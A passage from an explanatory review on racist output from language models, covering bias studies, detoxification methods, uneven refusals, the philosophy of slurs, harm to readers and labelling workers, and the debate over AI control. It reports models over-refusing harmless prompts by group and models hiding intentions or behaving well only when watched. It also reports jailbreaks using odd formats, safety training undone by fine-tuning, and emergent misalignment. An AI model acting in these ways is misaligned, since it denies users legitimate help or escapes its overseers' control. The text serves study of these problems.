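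Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried both a replication and that remedy. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When it saw one tweet at a time, it usually gave the standard version higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The researchers measured the gap as

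d = average difference in score / standard deviation of the differences,

where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For articulateness, d was between about 0.6 and 0.7 in all three models.

When the models received both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, the gaps generally widened. DeepSeek-V3's average gap grew by about half. So the dialect bias persisted in newer, post-trained models.

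The gaps were largest for articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and smallest for determination. The prompts were about the tweet, not its writer, so some of the bias may be a preference for standard written English. Such a preference would still hurt an applicant, but it differs from assuming that someone is lazy.

The study also appears to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, because naming the dialect often made the bias worse when two of the models compared tweets side by side. But the two studies tested overt prejudice differently. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, a subject that safety training covers heavily, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet with the name of its dialect. Safety training could have taught a model to praise African Americans without removing its bias against the dialect.

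As a remedy, they fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others, though the paper's lists of which traits improved are inconsistent. The effects were just as mixed when the model rated tweets side by side. Adding the missing examples is evidently harder than it sounds, although this was a single attempt on one small model.

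### Why the change may be real enough

Critics of the "hidden" view can point out that users see only a model's answers. If post-training reduced slurs from one in a thousand answers to one in ten million, most users would call that a real change, whatever remained in the weights. An inactive component is also not a secret intention. For example, a model's components that promote swearwords do nothing while it writes about gardening.

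Developers also would not want to delete everything to do with abuse, because they need a model that can identify abuse without producing it. A model that helps moderators has to recognise slurs, and Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity.

Some researchers are trying to make a deeper change by working on the responsible components directly. In *CausalDetox* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois looked for attention heads that were both necessary and sufficient for toxic text. For each head, they estimated the probability that

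the text is toxic with the head's signal and would not be toxic without it.

Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so the researchers calculated a lower bound from a statistical model. They then steered the highest-scoring attention heads away from toxicity while the language model generated text.

For Llama 3 8B on prompts derived from ToxiGen, this steering reduced the average toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.183, compared with 0.208 for an older way of choosing heads. Two people also rated the outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. Their average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of only three or four texts in a sample of 60. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent. On another dataset, one setting cut Llama's toxicity score from 0.475 to 0.011 while its fluency rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45.

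Steering has to run every time the model writes, so the team also tried a permanent change. Fine-tuning 18 heads lowered the score from 0.250 to 0.220 without steering. Wang and colleagues call this unlearning, but their method trains the chosen heads to give a clearer signal of toxicity. It therefore seems to concentrate the tendency in a few heads, where steering can reach it, more than it deletes the tendency. When they both fine-tuned and steered 36 heads, the score fell to 0.169. This resembles the 4chan experiment, in which a more distinct representation of abuse made the model easier to control.

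Another method, called DINM, edits the weights that seem to produce abuse. According to Surana and colleagues, its developers argue that ordinary fine-tuning and DPO may only suppress those weights, while DINM changes them permanently. Such edits can also damage harmless abilities, so they need careful checking.

### What "removed" could mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "removed" to mean different things. It might mean that slurs no longer appear in ordinary use, which researchers can test by sampling enough responses to everyday requests to catch a rare event. It might also mean that slurs stay rare when conditions change, such as after further training or during a jailbreak, or that the model can no longer produce them at all.

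Post-training has come closest to the first but often fails the second. Lee and colleagues cite research in which as few as 100 fine-tuning examples undid a model's safety training. In *Safety Pretraining*, fine-tuning even on harmless mathematics problems weakened the models' refusals. Fine-tuning on insecure code has also made some models more discriminatory, an example of emergent misalignment.

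The third meaning is harder to test, because a model that produces no slurs might have lost the ability or might just not be using it. The speed of relearning could tell these apart. Researchers would fine-tune a safety-trained model on abusive text until slurs returned, then do the same with a similar model that had never learned them, and calculate

saving = 1 − (steps to bring slurs back) / (steps to teach them from scratch).

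If slurs came back after 100 training steps and the comparison model needed 5,000, the saving would be 98%, and the tendency would have been dormant. A saving near zero would be good evidence of removal. In a related test, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted prolonged attempts to teach them the missing biology. A slur is much simpler to learn than a laboratory method, so the comparison model might also learn quickly. To be informative, the test would need a common set of words and many repetitions.

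### Refusals that fall unevenly on groups

Safety training can also go too far. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, studied this in Llama 2, which Meta had reported as producing no toxic text on ToxiGen. They turned stereotypes from ToxiGen into harmless unfinished sentences, such as one about a person getting into a plane. They filled in names associated with different groups and labelled some 21,500 completions by hand.

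The older Llama 1, which had little safety training, gave harmful completions 6% of the time. For Llama 2, the rate was close to zero. But the largest Llama 2 model refused 41% of these harmless prompts, and another 9% of its responses were insulting refusals. Muslim names drew the most refusals. Given a prompt about a man who had signed up his children for something, the model suggested an art class when he was named "John" but declined to suggest activities that might promote violence when he was named "Mohammed".

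This is some of the clearest evidence that safety training hides the tendency rather than removing it, because the stereotype is visible in the refusal. The model had stopped completing the sentence with a harmful claim, but it still treated the name as a sign of danger. A toxicity score would probably have missed this, since the refusal is polite. Llama 2 is now an old model, though, and even at the time it was known for refusing too often.

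Later models still make similar mistakes. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, declined to write anything that might seem discriminatory. The same audit found weaker protection for disabled people. Airavata, an Indian model, gave unsafe replies to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model.

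Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it gave unsafe replies (r = −0.03). Airavata had high rates of both, while Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates. A developer can therefore reduce hateful output without causing many pointless refusals.

Refusals of genuinely hateful requests are also uneven. In Khorramrouz and Levy's test, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim, and least often when it was French, American or Taoist. Transgender people also drew more refusals than men or women, except from GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender. The pattern suggests that these models had partly learned which groups to be careful about, because a model that had lost the tendency to demean people would refuse whichever group the user named. Some developers, though, might want extra protection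 for groups that face more abuse.

Refusals can also depend on what users reveal about themselves. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia, varying the user's short introduction. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B never refused.

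Haq and Saldías blame safety filters that react to the mention of race, and they argue that writing in dialect gets around them. Their counts make the first claim doubtful and fit the second for only one of the two dialects they tested. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which might be confusion about an unfinished sentence. Requests in standard English with no introduction led to 95 evasions, compared with 16 for Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, and 116 for African American English. Saying "I'm Black" led to 630 evasions in about 2,200 attempts, which is still worrying, but the cause is unclear.

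Many of these errors happen because the model treats a word as dangerous whatever the sentence means, and slurs can cause the same mistake. In Gligorić and colleagues' test, GPT-4 often mistook mentions for uses. An assistant that refused whenever it made this mistake would turn away some students who ask where a slur comes from and some moderators who ask whether a post breaks the rules. A good test would therefore pair each request to insult someone with a slur with a request to explain the same word, and give credit only if the model refused the first and answered the second.

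## What harm the output does, and to whom

A slur from a language model can insult the person who reads it. It can also lower the standing of a whole group, which researchers call representational harm. People can use a model to harass someone, and bystanders who read hateful text may come to think worse of the group it demeans. The workers who read and label such text to help train models to avoid it may suffer too. Psychologists have measured how hate speech written by people affects its readers, and journalists have documented what some of the workers earned, but few researchers have measured how a model's slurs affect the people they demean.

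### Can a slur wrong anyone if nobody means it?

People who shout a slur usually hold the group in contempt, but as far as anyone can tell, a language model does not. A sceptic might conclude that its slurs are mere noise, like a parrot's. Whether that is right depends on what makes a slur offensive, and philosophers disagree about this.

Christopher Hom argues in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets* (2008) that a slur is offensive because of what the word means. On his account, it means roughly that people deserve discriminatory treatment because of bad qualities they have as members of a group. Racist institutions and practices gave the word this meaning, so it does not depend on the speaker's intentions, and a model's slur would be derogatory even if nobody intended it to be. The account also explains why a dictionary entry, which only mentions the word, insults nobody, but it explains less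 well why many people object to the word even in a quotation.

In *Slurring Words* (2013), Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs offend because people have prohibited them, whatever the words mean, and that breaking the prohibition offends those who respect it. A model can print a prohibited word, but a rule binds only those who can follow it, so the rule-breaker must be the user who asked for the word or the company that let the model print it. The account does not cover politely worded stereotypes. Critics also ask why people would have prohibited these words if nothing had been wrong with them before.

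Other accounts refer to the speaker's attitude. In *Expressivism and the Offensiveness of Slurs* (2013), Robin Jeshion argues that slurs express contempt for people because of their group. She treats this contempt as part of the word's conventional use, and people can express by convention what they do not feel, as when a company sends a form letter expressing regret. A model's slur could therefore express contempt even if the model feels none. Geoffrey Nunberg, in *The Social Life of Slurs* (2018), argues that a slur gets its force from the people who typically use it, and that a speaker who chooses the word sides with them. A model does not side with anyone, but it learned the word partly from those people's writing, and its output may sound like them to a reader.

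Most of these accounts allow a model's slur to be offensive without a hateful speaker, though whether it wrongs anyone is a separate question. A falling branch can injure a passer-by without wronging them, but if the landowner knew the branch was rotten, the passer-by has a complaint against the landowner. Similarly, someone insulted by a chatbot can have a complaint against a company that knew of the risk and did little about it, even if nobody there meant the insult. The complaint is about carelessness, so it is much weaker if the company took reasonable precautions and the slur was a very rare accident.

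### Waldron on public standing

In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is concerned more with where an insult appears than with the insult itself. He argues that a decent society assures all its members that they can work, shop and walk the streets as equals, an assurance most people take for granted. In his view, posters, leaflets and websites that portray a group as vermin or criminals undermine that assurance and encourage other bigots to think they are not alone. Waldron distinguishes this loss of standing from hurt feelings, which he does not think the law should try to prevent.

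On this argument, a public post matters far more than a private chat. A slur that one user requests and reads alone does not change what the group sees in public, but when Grok posts abuse of Muslims on X, Muslims and their neighbours can read it.

It is less clear what the people targeted by a slur should conclude from it. The assurance Waldron describes depends on how their fellow citizens regard them, and a reply that everyone knows a machine wrote is little evidence of that. The user's request is better evidence, as are any approving comments underneath. A company's decision to leave the post up is also evidence.

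Waldron claims, as part of his argument, that public hatred weakens people's confidence in their standing. Studies of human hate speech only partly support this claim.

### What human hate speech does to readers

The broadest summary of these studies is Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*. They reviewed 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. In 22 of them, researchers had assigned people at random to see hateful material or something else. Another 8 were experiments without random assignment, and 25 were correlational, which means that they compared people who had seen more or less hate in daily life. To combine the results, the reviewers converted each one to a standardised difference,

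d = (average of exposed people − average of unexposed people) / standard deviation,

where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table shows some of the combined results.

| Outcome | Type of study | d | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to the targeted group | Experiments | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 8 |
| Negative stereotypes | Experiments | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 | 9 |
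| Trust between groups | Experiments | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 | 2 |
| Depressive symptoms | Experiments | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 | 2 |
| Life satisfaction | Correlational | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 | 3 |
| Being a victim of abuse | Correlational | 0.72 | 0.47 to 0.97 | 3 |
| Violent behaviour offline | Correlational | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.61 | 2 |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.41 means the average exposed person has more negative attitudes than about 66% of unexposed people. This is a moderate effect, but the confidence interval almost reaches zero. For depressive symptoms, the corresponding share is 87%. That would be alarming if it held up, but it comes from only two results and is hard to reconcile with the review's finding that exposure did not produce negative emotions about the hateful content itself.

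The correlational results are weaker evidence about causes. People who receive abuse online may spend more time where abuse is common, which would produce the same association even if seeing hate did them no harm. Similarly, violent people may seek out hateful material.

Madriaza and colleagues also found that exposure did not seem to increase support for hateful content or political violence, and that it had no clear effect on local hate crime. The drop in trust, especially between targeted groups and the general population, fits Waldron's argument. His argument would also lead one to expect a change in how much discrimination members of minorities perceived, but they found no significant change.

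All these figures may be too high if journals prefer to publish positive findings. Madriaza and colleagues describe a similar dispute about violent video games. Craig Anderson and colleagues concluded that the evidence of an effect on aggression was strong, while Christopher Ferguson judged it weak or non-existent and blamed publication bias for the difference. The search for studies of hate speech ended in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

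### Does the evidence apply to machines?

The findings are most likely to apply when readers don't know that a machine wrote the text. Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen* describes a test in which people judged statements from the ToxiGen dataset, with three judges for each. For 90.5% of the machine-written statements, most of the judges thought a person had written them. The judges also rated machine-written and human-written text as similarly harmful. Many 4chan users also mistook Kilcher's bots for people. However, the judges in Microsoft's test were experienced at labelling toxic text, and rating a sentence as harmful is different from being hurt by it.

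Chatbot users know that a machine is writing, which could make a slur less upsetting or more so. There is no hostile stranger who might follow them home or return the next day. But people consult chatbots and search engines for information, so an insult to their group may look like a neutral verdict. They may also wonder why the company allowed it. It is unknown which reaction is stronger.

Very few experiments have shown hateful chatbot output to members of the targeted group and measured their reactions. One of the closest, *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), tested misunderstandings instead of insults. Wenzel and colleagues randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant that made either many or few errors. Black participants whose assistant made many errors reported lower self-esteem and greater self-consciousness than those whose assistant made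 few. White participants did not show this pattern. A machine with no attitude toward its users can therefore affect how they feel about themselves, at least briefly, although the sample was small.

Interviews are also rare. *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (Gadiraju et al., 2023) reports on focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and discussed its answers. Participants objected less to open abuse than to subtle, familiar stereotypes, such as the assumption that a disabled life is sad. These are first-hand accounts from people the output concerns, but they aren't about race and can't show how common such reactions are.

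A better experiment would show the same hateful passage to members of the group it attacks, telling some that a person wrote it, others that a chatbot wrote it on request, and others that a chatbot wrote it unasked. A control group would read something neutral. Researchers would need about 175 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3 between any two. An ethics committee would also have to approve showing hateful material to several hundred people it targets, which probably helps explain why the evidence is so limited.

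### Representational harm and stereotyped stories

Researchers have more data on what models write than on how it affects groups, and they disagree about what should count as harm to a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) proposes definitions based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech acts. Austin distinguished between the words a speaker utters, what the speaker does in uttering them, and the consequences. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, but the speaker is making a request, and someone often passes the salt as a result.

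Corvi and colleagues apply this to three kinds of output. Stereotyping, which can be flattering, treats the members of a group as alike, as different from outsiders, and as more genuine members if they have a certain trait. Demeaning a group marks it as inferior or deviant without treating any trait as a sign of genuine membership. Erasure ignores real differences between people, for example by denying that bisexuality exists. A slur would normally count as demeaning.

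On their account, such output is harmful when it entrenches an unjust social hierarchy, and it does so as soon as the system generates the text. Changes in readers' beliefs or feelings may follow immediately or later. This definition helps in deciding which outputs to count as harmful, but it means that part of the harm occurs by definition. A stereotype in an answer that nobody read would seem to count, and an experiment probably couldn't show whether one more sentence had entrenched a hierarchy.

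The largest study of such output in everyday writing tasks is *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), which collected 500,000 very short stories from five models of 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of 100 prompts about school, work and relationships, none of which mentioned race. Half the prompts described people with equal power, and half gave one character more power than another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

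The researchers inferred race from first names, using mainly Florida voter records in which people had stated their own race. Few names belong to only one group, so they divided each name among groups, counting "Maria", for example, as 72.3% Latina. In the prompts without a power difference, 71.0% to 84.1% of characters were white, depending on the model and subject, compared with about 59% of the US population.

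Other groups appeared much more often once a story needed someone weak. For each group, Shieh and colleagues calculated

subordination ratio = P(group | weaker role) / P(group | stronger role),

so that a ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often in the weaker role. The counts below come from the school stories of all five models.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
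| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 | undefined |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

In one story by Claude 2.0, John is the star of his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and struggles with Spanish although it is her first language. No sentence in the story is rude, and a toxicity classifier would probably not flag it. A pattern of such portrayals appears only when someone reads thousands of stories together.

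Shieh and colleagues report that people from minorities are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to encounter subordinate portrayals of their group than empowering ones. The highest ratio, 1,308.6, is for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Such ratios become huge when a group rarely appears in the stronger role, so they exaggerate the differences between groups. The exceptions include stories with a star student named Amari, which all came from PaLM 2, a model that kept reusing that name. But the table shows a strong bias even without the extreme figures.

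The stories are evidence about the models, but Shieh and colleagues inferred the harm to readers without showing the stories to any students. They rely on earlier psychology, especially research on stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a stereotype about their group lowers their performance. The names and pronouns in the stories resemble words from those experiments. This evidence for harm has weakened because some large replications have failed. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), for example, tested about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students and found no overall effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores. A child who repeatedly reads about a struggling Maria might still draw conclusions about who belongs at the top of the class, but nobody has yet measured this with such stories.

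### Harassment and the spread of prejudice

A harasser could use a model to write more messages, or to fit them better to the victim. Models can write abuse in bulk, as Kilcher's bots did on 4chan. Research on human harassment suggests that the harm could be serious. One review that Madriaza and colleagues cite found that young victims of cyberbullying were 2.35 times more likely than others to harm themselves. This association may not be causal, since children already in distress may be more likely to become targets.

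No one knows how much harassment language models have added. Reported incidents show that models can add to it, but a reliable count would require platforms to know which abusive messages a model had written. Harassers may also be limited more by accounts than by text. Anyone can copy and paste a slur, but sending 10,000 insults requires accounts that the platform will not block. Models probably help more with abuse that looks personal, such as a false story about the victim's family, which used to take time to write.

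The closest evidence on the spread of prejudice is again from human hate speech. Madriaza and colleagues found that, besides affecting attitudes, hateful comments attracted more hateful comments (d = 0.51), though this estimate comes from only two results and the lower end of its confidence interval is close to zero. If machine-written comments have the same effect, a bot could start a hostile thread that people then continue.

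Models also tend to divide people into "us" and "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models, and some of the post-trained ones, wrote completions that favoured the speaker's own group and were hostile to outsiders. Human writing generally shows the same bias, which is not specifically racial. The study measured the text, not readers' reactions to it. The larger fear that models will gradually make whole societies more prejudiced goes well beyond the evidence.

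### The people who read hateful text for pay

Harm to workers is better documented, because there are contracts, payslips and interviews. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, investigated a project that OpenAI began in November 2021 to get labelled examples for training a toxic-text detector. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi. OpenAI confirmed that the work helped it build a detector into ChatGPT and remove toxic text from training data.

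About three dozen workers were split into three teams, one each for hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said that this also had to cover costs such as infrastructure and team leaders.

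Sama disputed several of the details.

| | Workers' accounts or documents | Sama's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Pay per hour after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; some offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

A worker who read 150 to 250 passages a shift would have had two to four minutes for each, and some passages were over 1,000 words long. By Sama's figure, the worker would have had nearly eight minutes. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

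All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. These accounts are credible, but four people are too few to show how common such harm was, and the worst example did not involve hate speech. Richard Mathenge, another worker, profiled in TIME, spent months with colleagues classifying hate speech as well as violent and sexual material. Nobody has published figures that separate the effect of reading racist text from the effect of reading the other material.

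Research on similar jobs makes lasting harm plausible. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025) describes moderators who decide within about 10 to 30 seconds whether to remove a post, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. It also cites extensive evidence that exposure to other people's suffering can cause secondary trauma, depression and anxiety in police officers and social workers. Moderators also see images and videos, so they may have a worse experience than someone who only reads text.

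Another group, red-teamers, tries to provoke a model into harmful output before its release. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that they have to think up the abuse themselves. Once they succeed, they document the result and start again.

Ending such work does not necessarily help the people who do it. Sama cancelled its contracts with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect images, some in illegal categories. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, while others lost their jobs. One said that the team had told managers the work was "a way to provide for our families." TIME (2026) reported in November that Sama was going into liquidation.

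The work continues elsewhere in Kenya. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder after months of labelling pornography and posing as a sex chatbot. Non-disclosure agreements make the harm harder to study, because workers who describe their jobs may be breaking a contract.

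Safety training therefore moves some of the harm from users to workers. A few dozen people read the worst text so that millions of others see less of it. That could be reasonable if the workers were well paid, free to refuse and properly cared for, but the Kenyan workers' accounts suggest that they were not. Models can now do part of this work. Microsoft said it had GPT-3 write the hateful examples in the ToxiGen dataset partly to spare people the mental strain of writing them.

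### The case that most of the output is harmless

Sceptics can accept much of this and still think that slurs from chatbots do little harm. In many cases, a user asks for the slur and reads it alone, and nobody in the targeted group knows that it exists. Anyone who dislikes the answer can ignore it more easily than an insult from a colleague or a neighbour. The web already contains more slurs than anyone could read, so one more makes no difference. The experiments on hate speech exposed people to material they had not chosen, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when someone seeks it out.

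This argument is strong for private requests. The main remaining worry is that the text might make the user more prejudiced, but someone who asks for racist abuse probably has firm opinions already. The argument would apply even to a model that produced slurs quite often, provided only willing readers saw them.

Public output can expose people to slurs they did not request. When users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts in March 2026, the replies appeared on X, where other people could read them. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 users each request a slur and read it in private, possibly no member of the targeted group sees one. If instead one user requests a slur in public and 50,000 people see the reply, 4% of whom belong to the group, 2,000 members see it without asking. Counting only the slurs produced would make the first case seem 1,000 times worse.

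People can't ignore a post until they have read enough of it to know what it is. Grok's false claim that Diogo Jota had murdered his brother could also harm Jota's reputation among strangers, whether or not his family chose to read it.

Sceptics can reply that public anger is not a measure of harm. *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists the harm as psychological and reputational. But that label is based on the posts and the outrage over them, without any measurement of how fans or believers were affected. Toxic replies were also rare in the @GrokSet collection from 2025, though it may have missed the worst posts. The public posts of March may therefore have hurt a few people badly, many people slightly, or mostly people who went looking for them after reading the news. X's records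 of who saw each reply, and when, would help show which.

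## What slurs are taken to show about the risks of AI

People who disagree about the dangers of AI often point to the same racist output. Some critics count it among the many harms that AI already causes, and say that warnings about human extinction draw attention and money away from those harms. Others care less about the slur than about a company's failed attempt to prevent it, and ask how such a company could control a much more powerful system.

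### The present-harm argument

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the critics' case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and the spread of hate speech in languages other than English. They argue that language models make matters worse by reproducing "every kind of bigotry found on the Internet" in text that sounds authoritative. They contrast these harms with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, in which hundreds of industry leaders warned of a risk of extinction from AI. In their view, research reports from AI companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

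A reader could accept that AI does harm now without accepting that extinction is a fantasy or that talking about it crowds out other problems. Racist output can hurt people, although researchers have rarely measured how much. The claim that extinction is a fantasy has become harder to defend. Bender and Hanna base it partly on the view that language models cannot reason, and compare them to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toy that gives random answers to questions. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into computers. That doesn't make extinction likely, but it makes the comparison a poor guide to what these systems can do.

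Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, treats whether the risk is real as a core issue in the dispute. There is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere if the danger is imaginary, but if it is real, trying to silence discussion of it is a mistake, whatever the effect on other causes.

Some critics also suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected this in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He said the worries were decades old and predated OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company can still use an old idea in marketing, and Krueger conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger for that purpose.

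### Alexander's argument

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the writer Scott Alexander used chatbots' racist remarks to argue that developers lacked control over their systems. What mattered to him was that OpenAI considered the remarks important, whether or not they were. The company had some of the best researchers in the field, strongly wanted to avoid bad headlines, and used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the leading technique of the time. Users still got offensive and dangerous answers almost at once.

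Some users got past a model's refusals by putting a forbidden request in a bizarre style or format. Alexander found these cases especially informative, because a person who refused to help with a crime would not agree just because the question came in baby talk. So the model was not simply copying racist people, and its training had apparently not taught it the rule its developers had in mind.

Alexander then gave reasons to doubt that more of the same training would be enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Halving the failure rate took about 6,000 examples of bad output, and clever users could still get around the restriction. Companies also want answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and punishing one fault can encourage another. In one of his examples, ChatGPT avoided saying that men are taller than women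 on average, presumably because the question resembled an offensive one.

The last step in the argument is that a company can apologise for an offensive answer and retrain the model, but may not get that chance with future systems. A single failure might be a disaster, or a system might behave well only while people are watching. Researchers had told Alexander that they had no better technique ready for such systems. He concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their AI, and that people who want less racist chatbots and people who fear for humanity's survival ought to be allies.

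### Does the fall in slurs count against it?

Redwood's figure is less discouraging than it sounds. Suppose that every further 6,000 examples halved the failure rate again. To get from one offensive answer in 100 to one in a billion, a company would need

log₂(10,000,000) ≈ 23 halvings,

or about 140,000 examples, which a large company could easily afford. Alexander's pessimism therefore depends on progress slowing down. He suspected that it would, but one experiment on violent fiction could not establish this.

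Later results suggest that he was too pessimistic about offensive text in particular. For example, the small post-trained Llama models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested almost never gave unsafe replies to ToxiGen's hateful prompts. This counts against his claim that training from human feedback does not work very well.

It weakens his conclusion much less, because he expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem. He thought chatbots might reach the usual standard of computer security, which keeps out everyone except determined experts. Events have roughly followed that forecast. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), users can still jailbreak every AI system to date, often within hours of its release. But his argument is compatible with both many slurs and few, so neither outcome supports it much.

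Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on the number of chances to fail. At one failure in ten million, a chatbot that gives a billion answers will produce about 100 slurs, which its maker can survive. If a system made a billion decisions and each could cause a disaster at the same rate, a disaster would be almost certain. But few systems have nearly that many chances to do irreversible harm, and with 1,000 such decisions the risk would be only 0.01%.

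This calculation is reassuring only if failures are random. A system that hid its intentions and waited for the best moment to act would not fail at random, and its behavior on less important occasions would be no guide to its behavior on the important one. Alexander's argument is most alarming if future systems might behave like this, so it matters whether slurs provide any evidence that they would.

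### Is a forbidden word like an unwanted goal?

Slurs seem to be among the easiest things to prevent, because developers can list the words and anyone can see when one appears. A company that can't enforce such a simple rule seems unlikely to enforce a subtle one, such as that a model must never deceive the people in charge of it.

But the rule against slurs is more complicated than it looks, because it has to allow mentions of a slur. Developers also have to enforce it against huge numbers of users, some of whom treat breaking it as a game. An AI system that does accounting inside one company would have fewer people trying to make it break its rules.

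When a model produces racist abuse at a user's request, it obeys the user against the developer's wishes. People who fear losing control of AI mostly worry about a system that obeys neither. The warnings that Google's system gave about being alone with members of certain groups are a little closer to that fear, since users had not asked for them and the company did not defend them. But nothing suggests that the system was trying to achieve something by giving them.

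Slurs are also easier to detect than hidden goals. Developers can find slurs in a model's answers and train against them, but a model with a hidden goal would give good answers during the same tests. Success in suppressing slurs therefore does not guarantee that the same methods would work against hidden goals, and failure to suppress a slur is only weak evidence that they would not.

How weak can be put in numbers, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose someone thinks it a toss-up whether present methods will be able to control much more capable systems. She believes that public incidents involving racist output were 95% likely by now if the methods are inadequate, and 80% likely even if they are adequate. After such an incident, her probability that the methods are inadequate should be

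0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%,

up from 50%. The incident would change her mind much more if she had thought that adequate methods would almost certainly have prevented it.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made some of its answers hostile to humanity in one test and racist in another. This effect, called emergent misalignment, links words and goals more directly. If a model started giving racist answers unprompted after training on an unrelated task, its developer would have good reason to check for other changes. A slur in that situation is a useful sign of possible wider changes, unlike one that a user extracts after an hour of trying.

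The computer scientist Yann LeCun is more optimistic. As Todd summarises his view in *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, making AI follow instructions and respect human values is an engineering problem like any other, and engineers will eventually solve it. The reduction in slurs is the sort of progress we would expect if he is right. However, engineers usually learn by investigating failures, which is possible only if somebody survives them. Alexander hoped for this reason that the first serious failures of AI would be small, and LeCun's optimism depends on their being so.

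### Was Grok out of control?

MIRI sees Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 as an early sign that AI is very difficult to control. It argues in a memo that automated processes "grow" a modern AI, and no engineer designs its behaviour piece by piece. When something goes wrong, according to MIRI, developers cannot find the root cause and have to patch the symptoms by trial and error. Pearls and Irritations' *If we don't control the AI industry*, a review of two books about AI, draws the same conclusion and quotes Musk saying it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler".

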